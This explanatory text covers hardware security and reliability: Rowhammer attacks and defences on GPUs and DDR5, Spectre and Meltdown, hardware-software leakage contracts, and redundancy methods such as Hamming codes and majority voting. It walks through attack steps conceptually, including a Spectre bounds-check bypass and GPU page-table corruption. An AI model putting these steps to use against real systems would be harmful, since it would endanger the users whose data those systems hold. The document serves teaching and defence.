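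Encrypting memory doesn't solve the problem by itself. When a bit flips in encrypted data, the processor decrypts the data into garbage and uses it anyway, unless it also checks whether the data has been altered. Google concludes that encryption without such a check offers no valuable defence.

### How graphics processors repeated the pattern

In 2025, *GPUHammer* reported eight bit flips in the graphics memory of an Nvidia A6000, but none on an A100 or a laptop's RTX 3080. A single flip cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. The researchers targeted the highest exponent bit of a weight stored in a 16-bit format. For a typical small weight, changing that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 65,536.

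Nvidia advised customers to switch on ECC, which reduces performance by roughly 10%, according to Sims in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* describes more serious attacks that three independent teams reported in April 2026. An unprivileged program could take over the whole computer by corrupting the GPU's page tables. Two of the attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, worked only if the computer's IOMMU, which limits the main memory a GPU can reach, was off, but the third, GPUBreach, worked even with it on.

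ECC still stopped all of these attacks, but it did not stop *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). With ECC off, *GPUThor* caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia GPU models, compared with GPUHammer's 16. In four memory banks on each GPU, it caused two flips in 387 groups of 16 bytes and three flips in two groups.

The sheer number of flips explains most of this. If $n$ flips land at random among $W$ groups, the expected number of groups with two flips is about

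$$\frac{n^2}{2W}$$

On the most vulnerable GPU, an A5000, the four banks hold about 17 million groups and had about 94,000 flips. Chance alone would produce about 265 double flips, and Lin's team found 306. At GPUHammer's rate, chance would produce about one double flip in 500,000 gigabytes. The expected number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips, so 1,000 times as many flips produce a million times as many double flips. ECC could therefore go from adequate to inadequate within about a year, even though the error-correcting code had not changed.

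When ECC detects a double flip, the GPU shuts down the running programs, but Lin and colleagues found a delay of about 10 milliseconds during which the attacker's program could still use the corrupted data. They showed that an unprivileged program could gain administrator access through an A6000 with ECC on. They also caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, each of which disabled the GPU until it was reset. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reported in September 2026 that no patch was available.

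### Phoenix and DDR5

DDR5 memory resisted Rowhammer better than DDR4, and outsiders did not know why. Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) found the reason by reverse-engineering DDR5's Target Row Refresh (TRR) defence. ETH Zurich and Google disclosed the work, *Phoenix*, in September 2025. DDR5's TRR had considerably fewer blind spots than DDR4's, and they were spread over many refresh intervals. An attack had to stay synchronised with the memory over thousands of refreshes, which existing methods could not do. The protection depended on this limitation, which Phoenix removes by detecting missed refreshes and correcting its timing.

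A Rowhammer attack by researchers at ETH Zurich flipped bits on all 15 memory modules tested. On an ordinary DDR5 computer with default settings, it gave them administrator access in as little as 109 seconds. The researchers told The Hacker News that the on-die error correction (ECC) in DDR5 chips did not prevent this (*RowHammer Attack*, 2025).

All 15 modules came from SK Hynix, and Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* notes that the team used only one AMD platform. The results therefore provide little evidence about DDR5 from Samsung or Micron. INCIBE's vulnerability record *CVE-2025-6202* (2025) lists SK Hynix modules made from January 2021 to December 2024 as affected.

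The memory cells may not have become more fragile. Jattke measured two DDR5 devices and found them about as vulnerable as DDR4. This is a small sample, but it gives some reason to doubt the speculative DDR5 threshold of around 500 activations.

After Phoenix, AMD went back to changing how memory is refreshed. Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*, reports that new firmware for some Ryzen motherboards uses a "Mixed Refresh Mode" by default. The Phoenix team had measured a slowdown of 8.4% when they tripled the refresh rate, but AMD's method is different and its effect on performance is still unclear. Some users who had tuned their memory for speed may see crashes. They can switch the mode off, but they then lose the protection. Antipov adds that nobody has confirmed a Rowhammer attack outside a laboratory.

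### Counting every activation

Marazzi and colleagues conclude that future memory needs a more principled defence, such as a counter for every row. JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, has added one to DDR5 as an option, called per-row activation counting (PRAC). It works as follows:

1. Each row has extra cells that store a count of its activations.
2. When the chip closes a row, it reads the count, adds one and writes it back.
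3. If the count reaches a set limit, the chip sends an alert to the memory controller.
4. The controller can continue normal work for up to 180 nanoseconds. It then has to pause and send one, two or four commands that each give the chip 350 nanoseconds for repairs.
5. The chip uses that time to refresh the endangered neighbours and reset the count.

The limit must be far enough below the number of activations that can flip a bit to allow for any activations between the alert and the repair, including those that occur while other rows wait their turn.

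Counting activations slows memory down even when nobody is attacking. *PRACtical* (Nazaraliyev, Ganjisaffar and colleagues, 2025) reports that closing a row takes 36 nanoseconds instead of 15. The minimum time between activations in the same bank rises less, from 47 to 52 nanoseconds, because the standard also shortens another step. An alert also stops all the banks on a memory channel, typically 64, although in the paper's simulations only 1.16 banks on average needed repairs.

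The overall slowdown depends on the memory's speed. Woo and colleagues estimate an average of 2.2% for DDR5 running at 3,200 million transfers a second, but 14% at 8,000 million, where the fixed delays matter more. They also cite an early Samsung estimate that the counters would enlarge the core of the chip by about 9%, a significant cost in a market where buyers care a great deal about price.

PRAC has therefore done little for existing computers. Google, which helped to define it, says current DDR5 systems lack it and expects support in future versions of DDR5 and in LPDDR6. Woo's team are unsure whether commercial DDR5 products will adopt it, but expect wider use in DDR6, where it may become mandatory.

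### What the counters reveal

PRAC makes the timing of memory accesses depend on what programs have been doing. In *When Mitigations Backfire*, Woo and Saileshwar (2025) show that this creates a side channel, which they call PRACLeak. The pause after an alert delays every program using the same memory channel, so one program can detect that another has been activating a row heavily.

If two programs have data in the same row, the leak is more precise. For example, if the limit is 500 and one program detects a pause after activating the row once, it can infer that the other had activated it 499 times. In a simulation, Woo and Saileshwar recovered bits of a secret key in fewer than 200 encryptions, though they attacked a type of encryption software already known to leak information through its memory accesses.

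They solve this by doing the repairs at fixed times, whatever the programs are doing, so nobody can infer the programs' activity from the pauses. This reduces performance by 3.4% for memory in which bits flip after 1,024 activations.

The counters' logic can also be wrong. The PRAC standard leaves many details to manufacturers, and researchers had already broken some proposed designs with attacks they worked out by hand. In *AutoPRAC*, Qu and Saileshwar (2026) automated the search for such attacks with a model checker, a program that systematically explores the states a design can reach. They found that the way MOAT, a leading proposal, resets its counters could let up to 34 activations beyond the Rowhammer threshold go undetected.

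Lowering the limit by 34 might compensate for this flaw. That would be a minor change if the threshold were 5,000, but a large one if it were 100. The model checker also cannot verify that the threshold is right for a given chip, because it checks only the counting logic, not the silicon.

### The case for chance

A chip may not need to count every activation if it chooses which rows to protect at random. In a scheme called MINT, the chip divides activations into windows and picks one activation at random from each. At the end of the window, it refreshes the neighbours of the row activated by that pick. An attacker who knows the whole design still can't predict which activation the chip will pick.

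The weakness is bad luck. Suppose a victim row flips after 1,000 activations of its neighbours, 500 on each side, and an attacker spreads them out at one per window. If a window contains $w$ activations, the chance that the chip never picks one of them is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{w}\right)^{1000}$$

With 72 activations per window, that probability is about one in 1.2 million, which is too risky because an attacker can make thousands of attempts every second. With 24, it falls to about 3 in $10^{19}$. But shorter windows mean more interruptions, even on computers that are not under attack. Woo and colleagues find that MINT slows memory-intensive programs by 1.4% at a threshold of 1,000 activations on each side, 7.1% at 500 and 17.5% at 250.

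An alternative, PrISM, keeps the windows long but adds a history of the rows it has sampled. In one configuration, it samples seven of every 72 activations, and the history covers the last 41 windows. A row activated once in every window has a better than 98% chance of appearing in that history. If the chip samples the row again, it schedules an extra repair. Ordinary programs rarely return to the same row so persistently, so they cause few extra repairs.

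At a threshold of 500, PrISM needs only 625 bytes of extra memory per bank and causes an average slowdown of 0.2%, compared with 14% for PRAC. These figures come from PrISM's designers, and no manufacturer is known to have built it yet. PrISM also uses PRAC's alert system to request repairs when a program keeps activating the same row, so it may have a timing leak similar to PRACLeak.

Google criticises TRR and ECC as "probabilistic countermeasures" whose behaviour attackers can learn to predict because it isn't random enough. MINT and PrISM are also probabilistic, but their random sampling avoids this problem if the chip's random numbers are unpredictable and the designers have calculated the odds correctly.

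### Who should fix it?

Cojocar and Leong argue that no company can fix Rowhammer alone. Memory makers know the layout of their chips, but outsiders find it hard to check protections that work entirely inside the chip. The memory controller can track which addresses programs use, but it needs accurate information about the chip. Cojocar and Leong therefore favour defences that involve both the chip and the controller, such as PRAC, combined with ECC and independent testing. Intel now works with outside laboratories to identify memory that has been assessed for Rowhammer resistance.

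This is a reasonable division of labour, but it lets each company wait for the others to act. DDR5 already includes a cooperative defence called refresh management, in which the memory controller counts activations in each bank and gives the chip extra time for repairs. Jattke tested three Intel and AMD processors, and none used it, though the Intel processors had their own defence in the controller.

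### Does exact counting end the sequence?

A correct counter for every row would remove the weakness behind TRRespass, Blacksmith and Phoenix, because no pattern of accesses could keep a busy row from being noticed. But activations are only a proxy for what flips a bit, which is lost charge. If $N$ is the largest number of activations that PRAC allows before a repair, $d$ is the most charge a victim cell can lose per activation, and $Q$ is the loss that flips it, the data are safe only if

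$$N \times d < Q$$

PRAC controls $N$, but $d$ and $Q$ depend on the chip. In the earlier example, a cell flipped after losing 78,000 electrons. A limit of 500 activations would protect it as long as each activation removed fewer than 156. In a RowPress attack, the attacker keeps a row open for longer, so each activation does more damage. If each one removed 300 electrons, the cell would flip after 260 activations, before the counter raised an alert.

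PRAC could also refresh the wrong rows. In ColumnDisturb, a recently discovered effect, activity in one row disturbs cells that share its vertical wires, including cells far beyond the nearby rows that PRAC refreshes. Woo's team leave both RowPress and ColumnDisturb outside their main threat model, although they discuss possible extensions.

Exact counting therefore relies on an assumption about the physics of the chip rather than the attacker's behaviour. This is still progress, because manufacturers can't list every program an attacker might write, but they can measure how much disturbance their cells tolerate. If they find a worse case, they can lower the limit or count long activations more than once. But they would have to measure the weakest cell in every chip they sell, under every condition in which customers will use it. Cojocar and Leong expect new variants of the attack and think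 Rowhammer is "unlikely to be solved completely".

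## How can a processor obey its specification and still reveal secrets?

Unlike Rowhammer, which works because memory violates its specification, Spectre and Meltdown don't require the processor to produce any wrong results. The two attacks, published in January 2018, exploit the methods processors use to avoid waiting for memory.

### Caches, predictions and discarded work

A read from main memory can take hundreds of clock cycles, while a read from a cache takes only a few. The program gets the same data either way. Caches copy data in blocks called lines, typically of 64 or 128 bytes.

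Branches cause delays too. Suppose a program should do one thing if a number in main memory is below 16 and something else if it isn't. While waiting for the number to arrive, the processor predicts the outcome from earlier ones, saves a copy of its registers and starts work on the predicted path. This is called speculative execution. If the prediction was right, the processor has saved time. If it was wrong, the processor restores the registers, discards the results and takes the other path.

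*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) reports that processors routinely run nearly 200 instructions ahead in this way. It calls an instruction transient if the processor runs it and later discards its results. The ISA requires the processor to leave no trace of transient instructions in registers or memory, but it doesn't mention caches, so data those instructions fetched can stay in the cache. Designers had assumed this was harmless.

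### One secret bit and two memory locations

Suppose a web page contains a program that may read the 16 entries of its own array, numbered 0 to 15. The browser adds a check before each read, so that a request for any other entry returns "out of range". A secret bit belonging to the browser happens to be where entry 1,000 would be. The program also owns two memory locations, A and B, in different cache lines. A Spectre attack could then go as follows:

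1. The program makes many valid requests, so the processor comes to predict that the check will pass.
2. The program clears A, B and the array's length from the cache. The next check will have to wait for the length to arrive from main memory.
3. The program requests entry 1,000. The processor predicts that the check will pass and reads the secret bit. It then uses the bit to calculate an address, and reads A if the bit is 0 or B if it is 1.
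4. The length arrives, and the check fails. The processor discards the secret bit and everything it calculated from it, and the program receives "out of range".
5. The program times a read of A and a read of B. If A takes 5 cycles and B takes 200, the secret bit was 0.

The program never receives the bit, but it can infer the bit's value from which location is fast to read. Repeating the procedure with other entry numbers reveals other bits.

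In a second form of the attack, known as Spectre v2, an attacker can target a different program by finding instructions in it that would reveal a secret if the processor ran them at the wrong moment. Many branches are indirect, meaning the program calculates their destinations as it runs. The processor predicts these destinations from a table called the branch target buffer. Kocher's team used one program to fill this table with misleading entries, which made the processor speculatively jump to instructions the team had chosen in another program.

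### What Meltdown does differently

Operating systems used to include the kernel's memory in every program's range of addresses to make switching between the program and the kernel faster. The hardware marked those addresses as forbidden to the program. These addresses often covered all of the computer's physical memory.

*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) showed that affected Intel processors enforced this rule too late. When a program tried to read a forbidden address, the processor fetched the data and let the following instructions use it before stopping the program with an error. Those instructions could read A or B depending on the data, as in the Spectre example, and the choice was still visible in the cache after the processor discarded their results. The attack read memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second, fast enough to read all 16 gigabytes of a laptop's memory in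 about nine hours.

Meltdown bypasses a permission check in the hardware and doesn't need a wrong prediction. Spectre bypasses a check in the software by causing a wrong prediction, and it reads only memory that the targeted code is allowed to read. An attacker has to adapt Spectre to the target's software, but it works on a wider range of processors than Meltdown, including those from AMD and ARM.

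Meltdown and Spectre also require different remedies. Operating systems can stop Meltdown by removing nearly all of the kernel from each program's address range, which is called kernel page-table isolation. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) points out that this defence predates Meltdown and was designed against another side channel. Kernel page-table isolation does nothing against Spectre. A chip designer can also prevent Meltdown by withholding forbidden data from later instructions. Spectre has no equally simple fix, because branch prediction is meant to let the processor run ahead of a check.

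### Correct values at revealing times

*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) exactly defines a correct processor for simple designs that complete at most one instruction per cycle. Each time the processor officially completes an instruction, its registers and memory must match what the ISA prescribes, and they must not change at any other time. Processors that complete several instructions at once need a more elaborate definition, but it covers the same registers and memory.

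The Spectre example meets this standard. If the program runs once with the secret bit set to 0 and once with it set to 1, registers and memory go through the same sequence of values in both runs, apart from the secret itself, until the program reads the clock. No value violates the ISA. The runs leave different contents in the cache, which the translation $R$ discards, and those contents affect how long the next read takes.

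The clock reading is a value that depends on the secret, but the specification still allows it. An ISA normally specifies only that the counter keeps going up, not how far it goes up during a read, so increases of 5 and 200 are both correct.

A proof about values can therefore be true and still give no protection. Suppose somebody has proved that the browser's code returns "out of range" for every entry above 15. Rowhammer violates the proof's assumption about the hardware, so the proof no longer applies. Spectre leaves both the assumption and the theorem true, but the program can still find out the secret without ever receiving it.

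Meltdown is a less clear case. Lipp and colleagues write that no security problem arises "on the architectural level", since the processor reports the error and discards the forbidden data. But most people would take a rule against a program reading an address to mean that the program can't learn what is stored there, and on that reading the processor broke the rule.

### Is this physics or design?

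The blog post *Timing Leaks Everything* (2018) introduced the two attacks as "facing the awful truth that computers are physical machines". *Why 'Correct' Computers Can Leak Your Information*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, likewise attributes Spectre to the ISA being imperfect, "like any abstraction of the physical world".

*Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) proves its main point about timing in a mathematical model that contains no voltages, noise or randomness. In the model, a detailed machine simulates a simpler one, and several states of the detailed machine correspond to a single state of the simple one. If some of these states lead to faster execution than others, a program that can count steps can obtain information that the simple description leaves out. The paper concludes that such leaks are a feature of simulation in general.

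One way to test this is to imagine running the processor's circuit design in a software simulator and counting simulated cycles instead of real time. Spectre would still work. Rowhammer would not, unless the simulator also modelled the charge in each memory cell. By this test, Spectre is a leak between two levels of design, and better silicon wouldn't cure it. Physics comes in indirectly, because large memories are slow and that is why designers added caches and prediction. (Some other side channels, such as power consumption, radio emissions and sound, are physical in the full sense.)

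Designers chose to add the extra state and could in principle remove it, but they would lose much of the speed it provides. They can also add such state by accident, as PRACLeak showed with the counters meant to stop Rowhammer.

### Why a safe programming language is not enough

Many languages are designed to prevent one part of a program from reading another part's private data. Browsers relied on this protection to run code from different websites in a single process, which is a running program with its own memory. The protection comes mostly from checks, such as the one on the array, but a processor can run the code that follows a check before the check has finished.

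Mcilroy and colleagues had been defending V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and built working attacks to assess the threat. Code that obeyed all the rules of its language could exploit several kinds of misprediction to read any memory in the same process. The attacks read more than a kilobyte per second in C++, and more than 10 bytes per second in JavaScript with a coarse clock.

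A program can measure timing differences smaller than one step of its clock by repeating an operation, so coarser clocks offer less protection than browser makers had hoped. On a 3 GHz processor, a read from the fastest cache is about 9 cycles, or 3 nanoseconds, quicker than one from the next level. The clocks that languages offer typically advance in steps of 1,000 nanoseconds, but repeating the operation 1,000 times produces a measurable total difference of 3,000 nanoseconds. Mcilroy and colleagues argue that this works for almost any optimisation worth having, because one that stopped working after some number of repetitions would save only a fixed amount of time, which becomes negligible in a long program.

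The team then tried to protect the code that V8 generates, and measured the effect on Octane, a JavaScript benchmark:

| Defence | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Halt speculation at every branch | 2.8 times |
| Replace every indirect jump with a sequence that avoids the branch target buffer | 1.52 times |
| Cancel the address of any read that follows a wrong prediction | 19% |
| Force out-of-range array positions to 0 | 10% |

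The last two defences use arithmetic instead of a branch. For example, the code can multiply the requested position by 1 if it is valid and by 0 if it isn't. Even after a wrong prediction, the processor then reads position 0 instead of the secret. The multiplication doesn't change the program's official result, so a compiler that tracks only values may delete it. At Google, an engineer's improvement to V8 unintentionally removed some of the protections in this way.

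None of these defences covered every kind of speculation. The worst was variant 4, in which the processor reads a memory location too early and gets an old value, because it has wrongly predicted that a pending write will go elsewhere. Mcilroy and colleagues wrote that it "defeats everything we could think of" and concluded that no known software defence could guarantee confidentiality within a process on the processors of the time. Chrome instead adopted site isolation, which runs different websites in separate processes.

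The argument has two parts, and the first is better supported. The model shows convincingly that programs can measure differences in microarchitectural state. Whether a secret can get into that state depends on the processor and the language, and the evidence that it can is the team's own attacks and their failure to find a complete defence. This second part would not apply to a processor that never ran past a safety check while it had access to secret data. The reported performance losses also date from 2019 and apply to one JavaScript engine, so they are a poor guide to what a whole computer would lose today.

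The Google team tested only attacks within a process. Separate processes do not fully prevent these attacks, because Spectre v2 can cross from one process to another. Site isolation therefore works only if the hardware and operating system also keep one process from influencing predictions in another.

### Adding leakage to the specification

In 2018, Kocher's team argued that ISAs should state what a processor may reveal. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues formalized this idea in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2020). A hardware-software contract adds to the ISA a list of what the processor may reveal, such as the address of each memory access, and requires everything else to stay hidden.

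Let $\sigma$ be the registers and memory at the start, including the program, and let $\mu$ be the microarchitectural state, such as the caches. Let $K(\sigma)$ be everything that the contract allows the run to reveal, and $T(\sigma, \mu)$ everything that an attacker can measure. The processor satisfies the contract if

$$K(\sigma) = K(\sigma') \;\Rightarrow\; T(\sigma, \mu) = T(\sigma', \mu)$$

for all $\sigma$, $\sigma'$ and $\mu$. In other words, if the contract can't tell two runs apart, the attacker can't either. The programmer has to show that $K$ doesn't depend on the secrets. If both conditions hold, $T$ doesn't depend on the secrets, and the programmer has proved this without knowing how the processor's caches or predictors work.

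Reineke illustrates this with a small processor that takes 32 cycles to divide, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. It satisfies a contract under which each division may reveal its divisor. Under that contract, a program can safely divide a secret number by 7, but dividing 7 by a secret number might reveal the secret. The processor would violate a contract that let a division reveal only the number being divided, because dividing the same number by 0 takes one cycle and dividing it by 42 takes 32.

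Before Spectre, careful programmers of encryption software assumed a contract under which a processor reveals only which instructions run and which addresses they access. They kept secrets from affecting either, a practice called constant-time programming. Speculative processors violate this contract because transient instructions access addresses that the program would never access if it ran as specified. Guarnieri and colleagues therefore define a weaker contract that also exposes the addresses accessed on mispredicted paths. Their models of ordinary speculative processors satisfy it, but programmers then have to keep secrets out of those addresses too.

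The framework can also be used to work out which software a hardware defence protects. Several proposed designs delay certain reads, or the instructions that depend on them, until the processor has checked its prediction. Guarnieri and colleagues proved that, with these designs, ordinary bounds checks are enough to confine an untrusted program. But the designs don't fully protect encryption software, because it has to load its key during normal, non-speculative execution, and a mispredicted path could then leak the key.

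So far, researchers have verified only fairly simple processors against such contracts. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) describes one method, which Reineke says has verified a small open-source core and a simple processor that runs instructions out of order. Such methods can't yet handle complex commercial designs, which are also secret, so researchers test the real chips by looking for two inputs that a contract treats as identical but that leave different traces. This testing has uncovered several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors, but it can't prove that a processor satisfies a contract.

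Manufacturers have adopted part of the idea. Intel, ARM and RISC-V (an open ISA that anyone may implement) now offer instructions whose timing doesn't depend on the data they process. But the specifications don't rule out timing differences caused by speculation, and Reineke considers it an open question how to express their guarantees as a contract.

A contract also covers only the measurements included in its attacker model, so a contract about timing gives no guarantee about power consumption. Its guarantees depend on the processor computing correctly, since a wrong result can send the program down a path its author never considered. A defective core or a Rowhammer bit flip could therefore undermine a proof about what a program leaks, as well as a proof about what it computes.

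### New attacks in 2025 and 2026

Most computers still depend on patches for particular attacks. Processors defend against Spectre v2, for instance, by clearing or isolating the predictor's records before sensitive code runs. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich described an attack called Branch Privilege Injection, which exploits a delay in how some Intel processors updated these records. Because of the delay, a record made by an ordinary program could be labelled as the kernel's.

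TONTOU, which Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT presented in August 2026, exploits a different gap. Clubic's *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (2026) explains that Intel's and AMD's defences work only if nothing hostile happens between clearing the predictor and using it. Linux lets any user set very precise timers. The attacker sets many of them, hoping one will interrupt the kernel within that gap, and the kernel's response then refills the predictor with misleading records. With one AMD defence, the gap is only two instructions wide, according to Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack*.

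On an AMD Zen 2 computer with the default defences on, TONTOU read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 92% accuracy. It found the file of password hashes (scrambled versions of the passwords) in five of ten attempts, which took 18 minutes each on average. Trujillo and Yan also caused the necessary mispredictions on Intel processors but did not build a complete attack there.

In September, researchers in Amsterdam and Pisa disclosed Branch Target Reuse, an attack on just-in-time compilers, which generate machine code while a program runs and later delete it. Browsers, language runtimes and the operating system's kernel use such compilers, according to Kovacs's *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (2026). When new code replaces deleted code at the same address, the predictor may still hold the old destination. The processor can then jump into the middle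 of a new instruction and misread its bytes as different instructions, which the attacker has prepared. The researchers compare this to a common software bug in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, according to Spider's Web's *Nowa metoda ataku na procesory. Wykorzystuje funkcję, która miała przyspieszać komputer* (2026).

The team extracted the administrator's password hash from Linux on Intel processors. Reported speeds differ widely. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives 5.4 to 5.7 kilobytes per second, while Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* gives about 8 bytes per second. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who had found a 100-character hash could read it in about 13 seconds. Linux now clears the predictor when it reuses the memory in question. Linuxiac reports that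 the underlying behaviour also appeared on AMD and Arm processors, but that the complete attack works only on Intel's.

Researchers from CISPA and KU Leuven tested commercial RISC-V processors that run instructions out of order and found them vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants, according to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026). This supports the claim that Spectre doesn't depend on any particular ISA. On one chip, they read kernel memory at 338 bytes per second. Defences written for other processors don't transfer directly. The verified cores in the research on contracts also use RISC-V, so they differ from these chips in their simpler design rather than their ISA.

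Simha Sethumadhavan, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wrote in Computer Architecture Today that principled solutions exist but make processors slower and more complex and require several companies to cooperate. Each company can say that somebody else should fix the problem, and manufacturers can point out that nobody has seen a large-scale attack. Intel has decided not to add further defences against TONTOU, arguing that a real attack would depend on too many conditions.

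## How far can redundancy restore the abstract machine?

Redundancy means adding something that a perfect machine wouldn't need, such as extra bits, repeated calculations or spare computers, so that a system can detect an error and perhaps correct it. It does nothing against Spectre, because there is no wrong result to detect. Redundancy can work very well against faults, but only if the designer correctly predicted what kinds will occur.

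### Fault models

A fault model is a stated list of the ways in which hardware may misbehave. Engineers design a system to survive everything on the list, and promise nothing about anything else. These are the most common models:

| Fault model | What a faulty computer may do | Computers needed to survive one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Work correctly until it halts | 2 |
| Transient value error | Produce a wrong value, then work normally again | 3, plus a reliable voter |
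| Byzantine | Anything, including sending different values to different computers | 4 |

If computers fail only by stopping, one working computer is enough, because whatever it outputs is right. If they can produce wrong values, a disagreement between two computers shows that something is wrong but not which one is right, so a third is needed to form a majority.

Byzantine faults are harder. Suppose computers A, B and C have to agree whether to open a valve, and C sends "open" to A and "close" to B. When A and B compare what they received, A can't tell whether C sent two different messages or B is faulty and has misreported C's message. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that three computers can't solve this problem if one may be faulty, but four can. (Computers that sign their messages in a way nobody can forge need fewer.)

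Each model puts a very simplified version of some physics back into reasoning about software. Whether at most one bit in each group is wrong depends on how often particles strike, how close together the cells are and how often the hardware repairs them, but a programmer who uses the model never has to think about any of this. The simplification can be wrong. For example, a defective core violates the stopping model because it keeps running and returns wrong answers.

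Extra hardware can sometimes turn a difficult fault into one that is easier to handle. In a lockstep design, two processors run the same instructions and a comparator halts them if their outputs differ. A wrong value in one processor then appears to the rest of the system as a halt.

### A code that repairs one bit

Richard Hamming of Bell Labs published a way to correct single-bit errors in 1950. His smallest well-known code protects four data bits with three check bits. The check bits go in positions 1, 2 and 4, and the data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even:

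- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

For the data 1011, the check bits are 0, 1 and 0, and the stored word is 0110011.

Suppose the bit in position 5 flips, which gives 0110111. Checks 1 and 4 now fail because their groups contain an odd number of 1s, while check 2 passes. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 1 + 4 = 5, the position of the error, so the hardware flips that bit back. The method works for every position, including those of the check bits, because each position belongs to a different combination of groups.

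If positions 5 and 6 both flip, the word becomes 0110101. Checks 1 and 2 fail, which points to position 3, where the bit is correct. The hardware flips that bit anyway, producing 0100101, and reports a successful repair. The data bits are now 0101, and three of the four are wrong. If positions 3, 5 and 6 had all flipped instead, the word would also have been 0100101, and every check would have passed.

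An eighth bit, set to make the total number of 1s even, lets the hardware distinguish double flips from single ones. One flip makes the total odd. Two flips leave it even but cause at least one of the other checks to fail, so the hardware detects an error that it can't repair. Three flips make the total odd again, and the hardware treats them as a single flip. ECC memory commonly uses a larger version of this code, with eight check bits for every 64 data bits.

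That is a good choice if flips are independent. Suppose each of the 72 bits has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping before the hardware next checks the word. The chance of a single flip is then about $7 \times 10^{-8}$, and the chance of a double flip is

$$\frac{72 \times 71}{2} \times (10^{-9})^2 \approx 3 \times 10^{-15}$$

Single flips would be about 28 million times as common as double flips. A particle that upsets two neighbouring cells at once would invalidate this calculation, so designers often keep the bits of one word physically apart. *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that Rowhammer invalidates it too. MITRE's *MID-067*, a guide to protecting devices against Rowhammer, notes that ECC can still help detect an attack, since a burst of single-bit errors may indicate that one is under way.

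ECC protects a value only after the processor has produced it. If a defective core computes 2 + 2 as 5, the memory system will generate valid check bits for 5, and ECC won't detect the error.

### Three computers that vote

To catch errors in calculation, a system can run the same program on three computers and take the majority answer. Let $R$ be the probability that each computer works throughout a mission, and suppose that they fail independently and that the voter never fails. The system works if all three computers work, which has probability $R^3$, or if exactly two do, which has probability $3R^2(1-R)$. Its reliability is therefore

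$$R^3 + 3R^2(1-R) = 3R^2 - 2R^3$$

With $R$ = 0.99, the reliability with majority voting is 0.9997, so tripling the hardware cuts the chance of failure from 1% to about 0.03%. If $R$ is below one half, voting makes the system less reliable, because the majority is usually wrong.

Voting can also reduce reliability on long missions. If each computer fails permanently at a constant rate $\lambda$ and nobody repairs it, it lasts $1/\lambda$ on average. A system that votes among three such computers lasts only $5/(6\lambda)$ on average, because it stops working when the second computer fails. Voting is most useful on short missions, or when the system can repair or restart an outvoted computer.

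The formula depends heavily on independence. Suppose that each computer still fails 1% of the time, but that one tenth of those failures hit all three at once. The shared failures have a probability of 0.1%, and voting can't help with them. The independent failures have a probability of 0.9% per computer. The chance that the system fails is then

$$0.001 + 0.999 \times \left(3 \times 0.009^2 - 2 \times 0.009^3\right) \approx 0.0012$$

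or about 0.12%, four times as high as before. Four-fifths of the remaining risk comes from the shared failures, and buying more computers hardly reduces it:

| Computers | All failures independent | One tenth shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.030% | 0.124% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |

Identical computers may share a power supply, a design mistake in the processor or a bug in the software. Designers who want a more reliable system should therefore usually look for shared causes of failure before they add a fourth or fifth copy.

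The Space Shuttle's designers tried to allow for this. During launch and landing, four of the Shuttle's five general-purpose computers ran the same program in step and compared results, while the fifth ran a backup program written by a different contractor. NASA called off the first launch attempt, on 10 April 1981, because the fifth computer couldn't synchronise with the others. John Garman, a NASA software manager, later explained that the main program had a timing bug with a 1 in 67 chance of appearing when engineers switched on the first computer. The other three computers running that program took their timing from the first, so all four agreed and comparing their results could not reveal the error.

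Redundancy also takes time to act. On the JetBlue A320, people were hurt during a pitch-down that probably occurred while one flight computer was taking over from another.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

A real voter can fail too. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked whether a machine could be reliable if every part, including the voters, sometimes malfunctioned. His lectures on the question, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, appeared in print in 1956.

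He first showed what happens without any correction. If a one-bit memory has a probability $\varepsilon$ of flipping in each cycle, the probability that it is right after $s$ cycles is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(1 - 2\varepsilon)^s$$

With an error rate of 1%, the memory is right only 57% of the time after 100 cycles, little better than a coin toss. Gács (1986), who later worked on the same problem, concluded that a machine has to actively maintain stored information and that reliable computation from unreliable components needs massive parallelism.

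Now suppose that a voter has three inputs, each wrong with probability $\eta$, and that the voter itself errs with probability $\varepsilon$. If all these errors are independent, its output is wrong with probability

$$\eta^* = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

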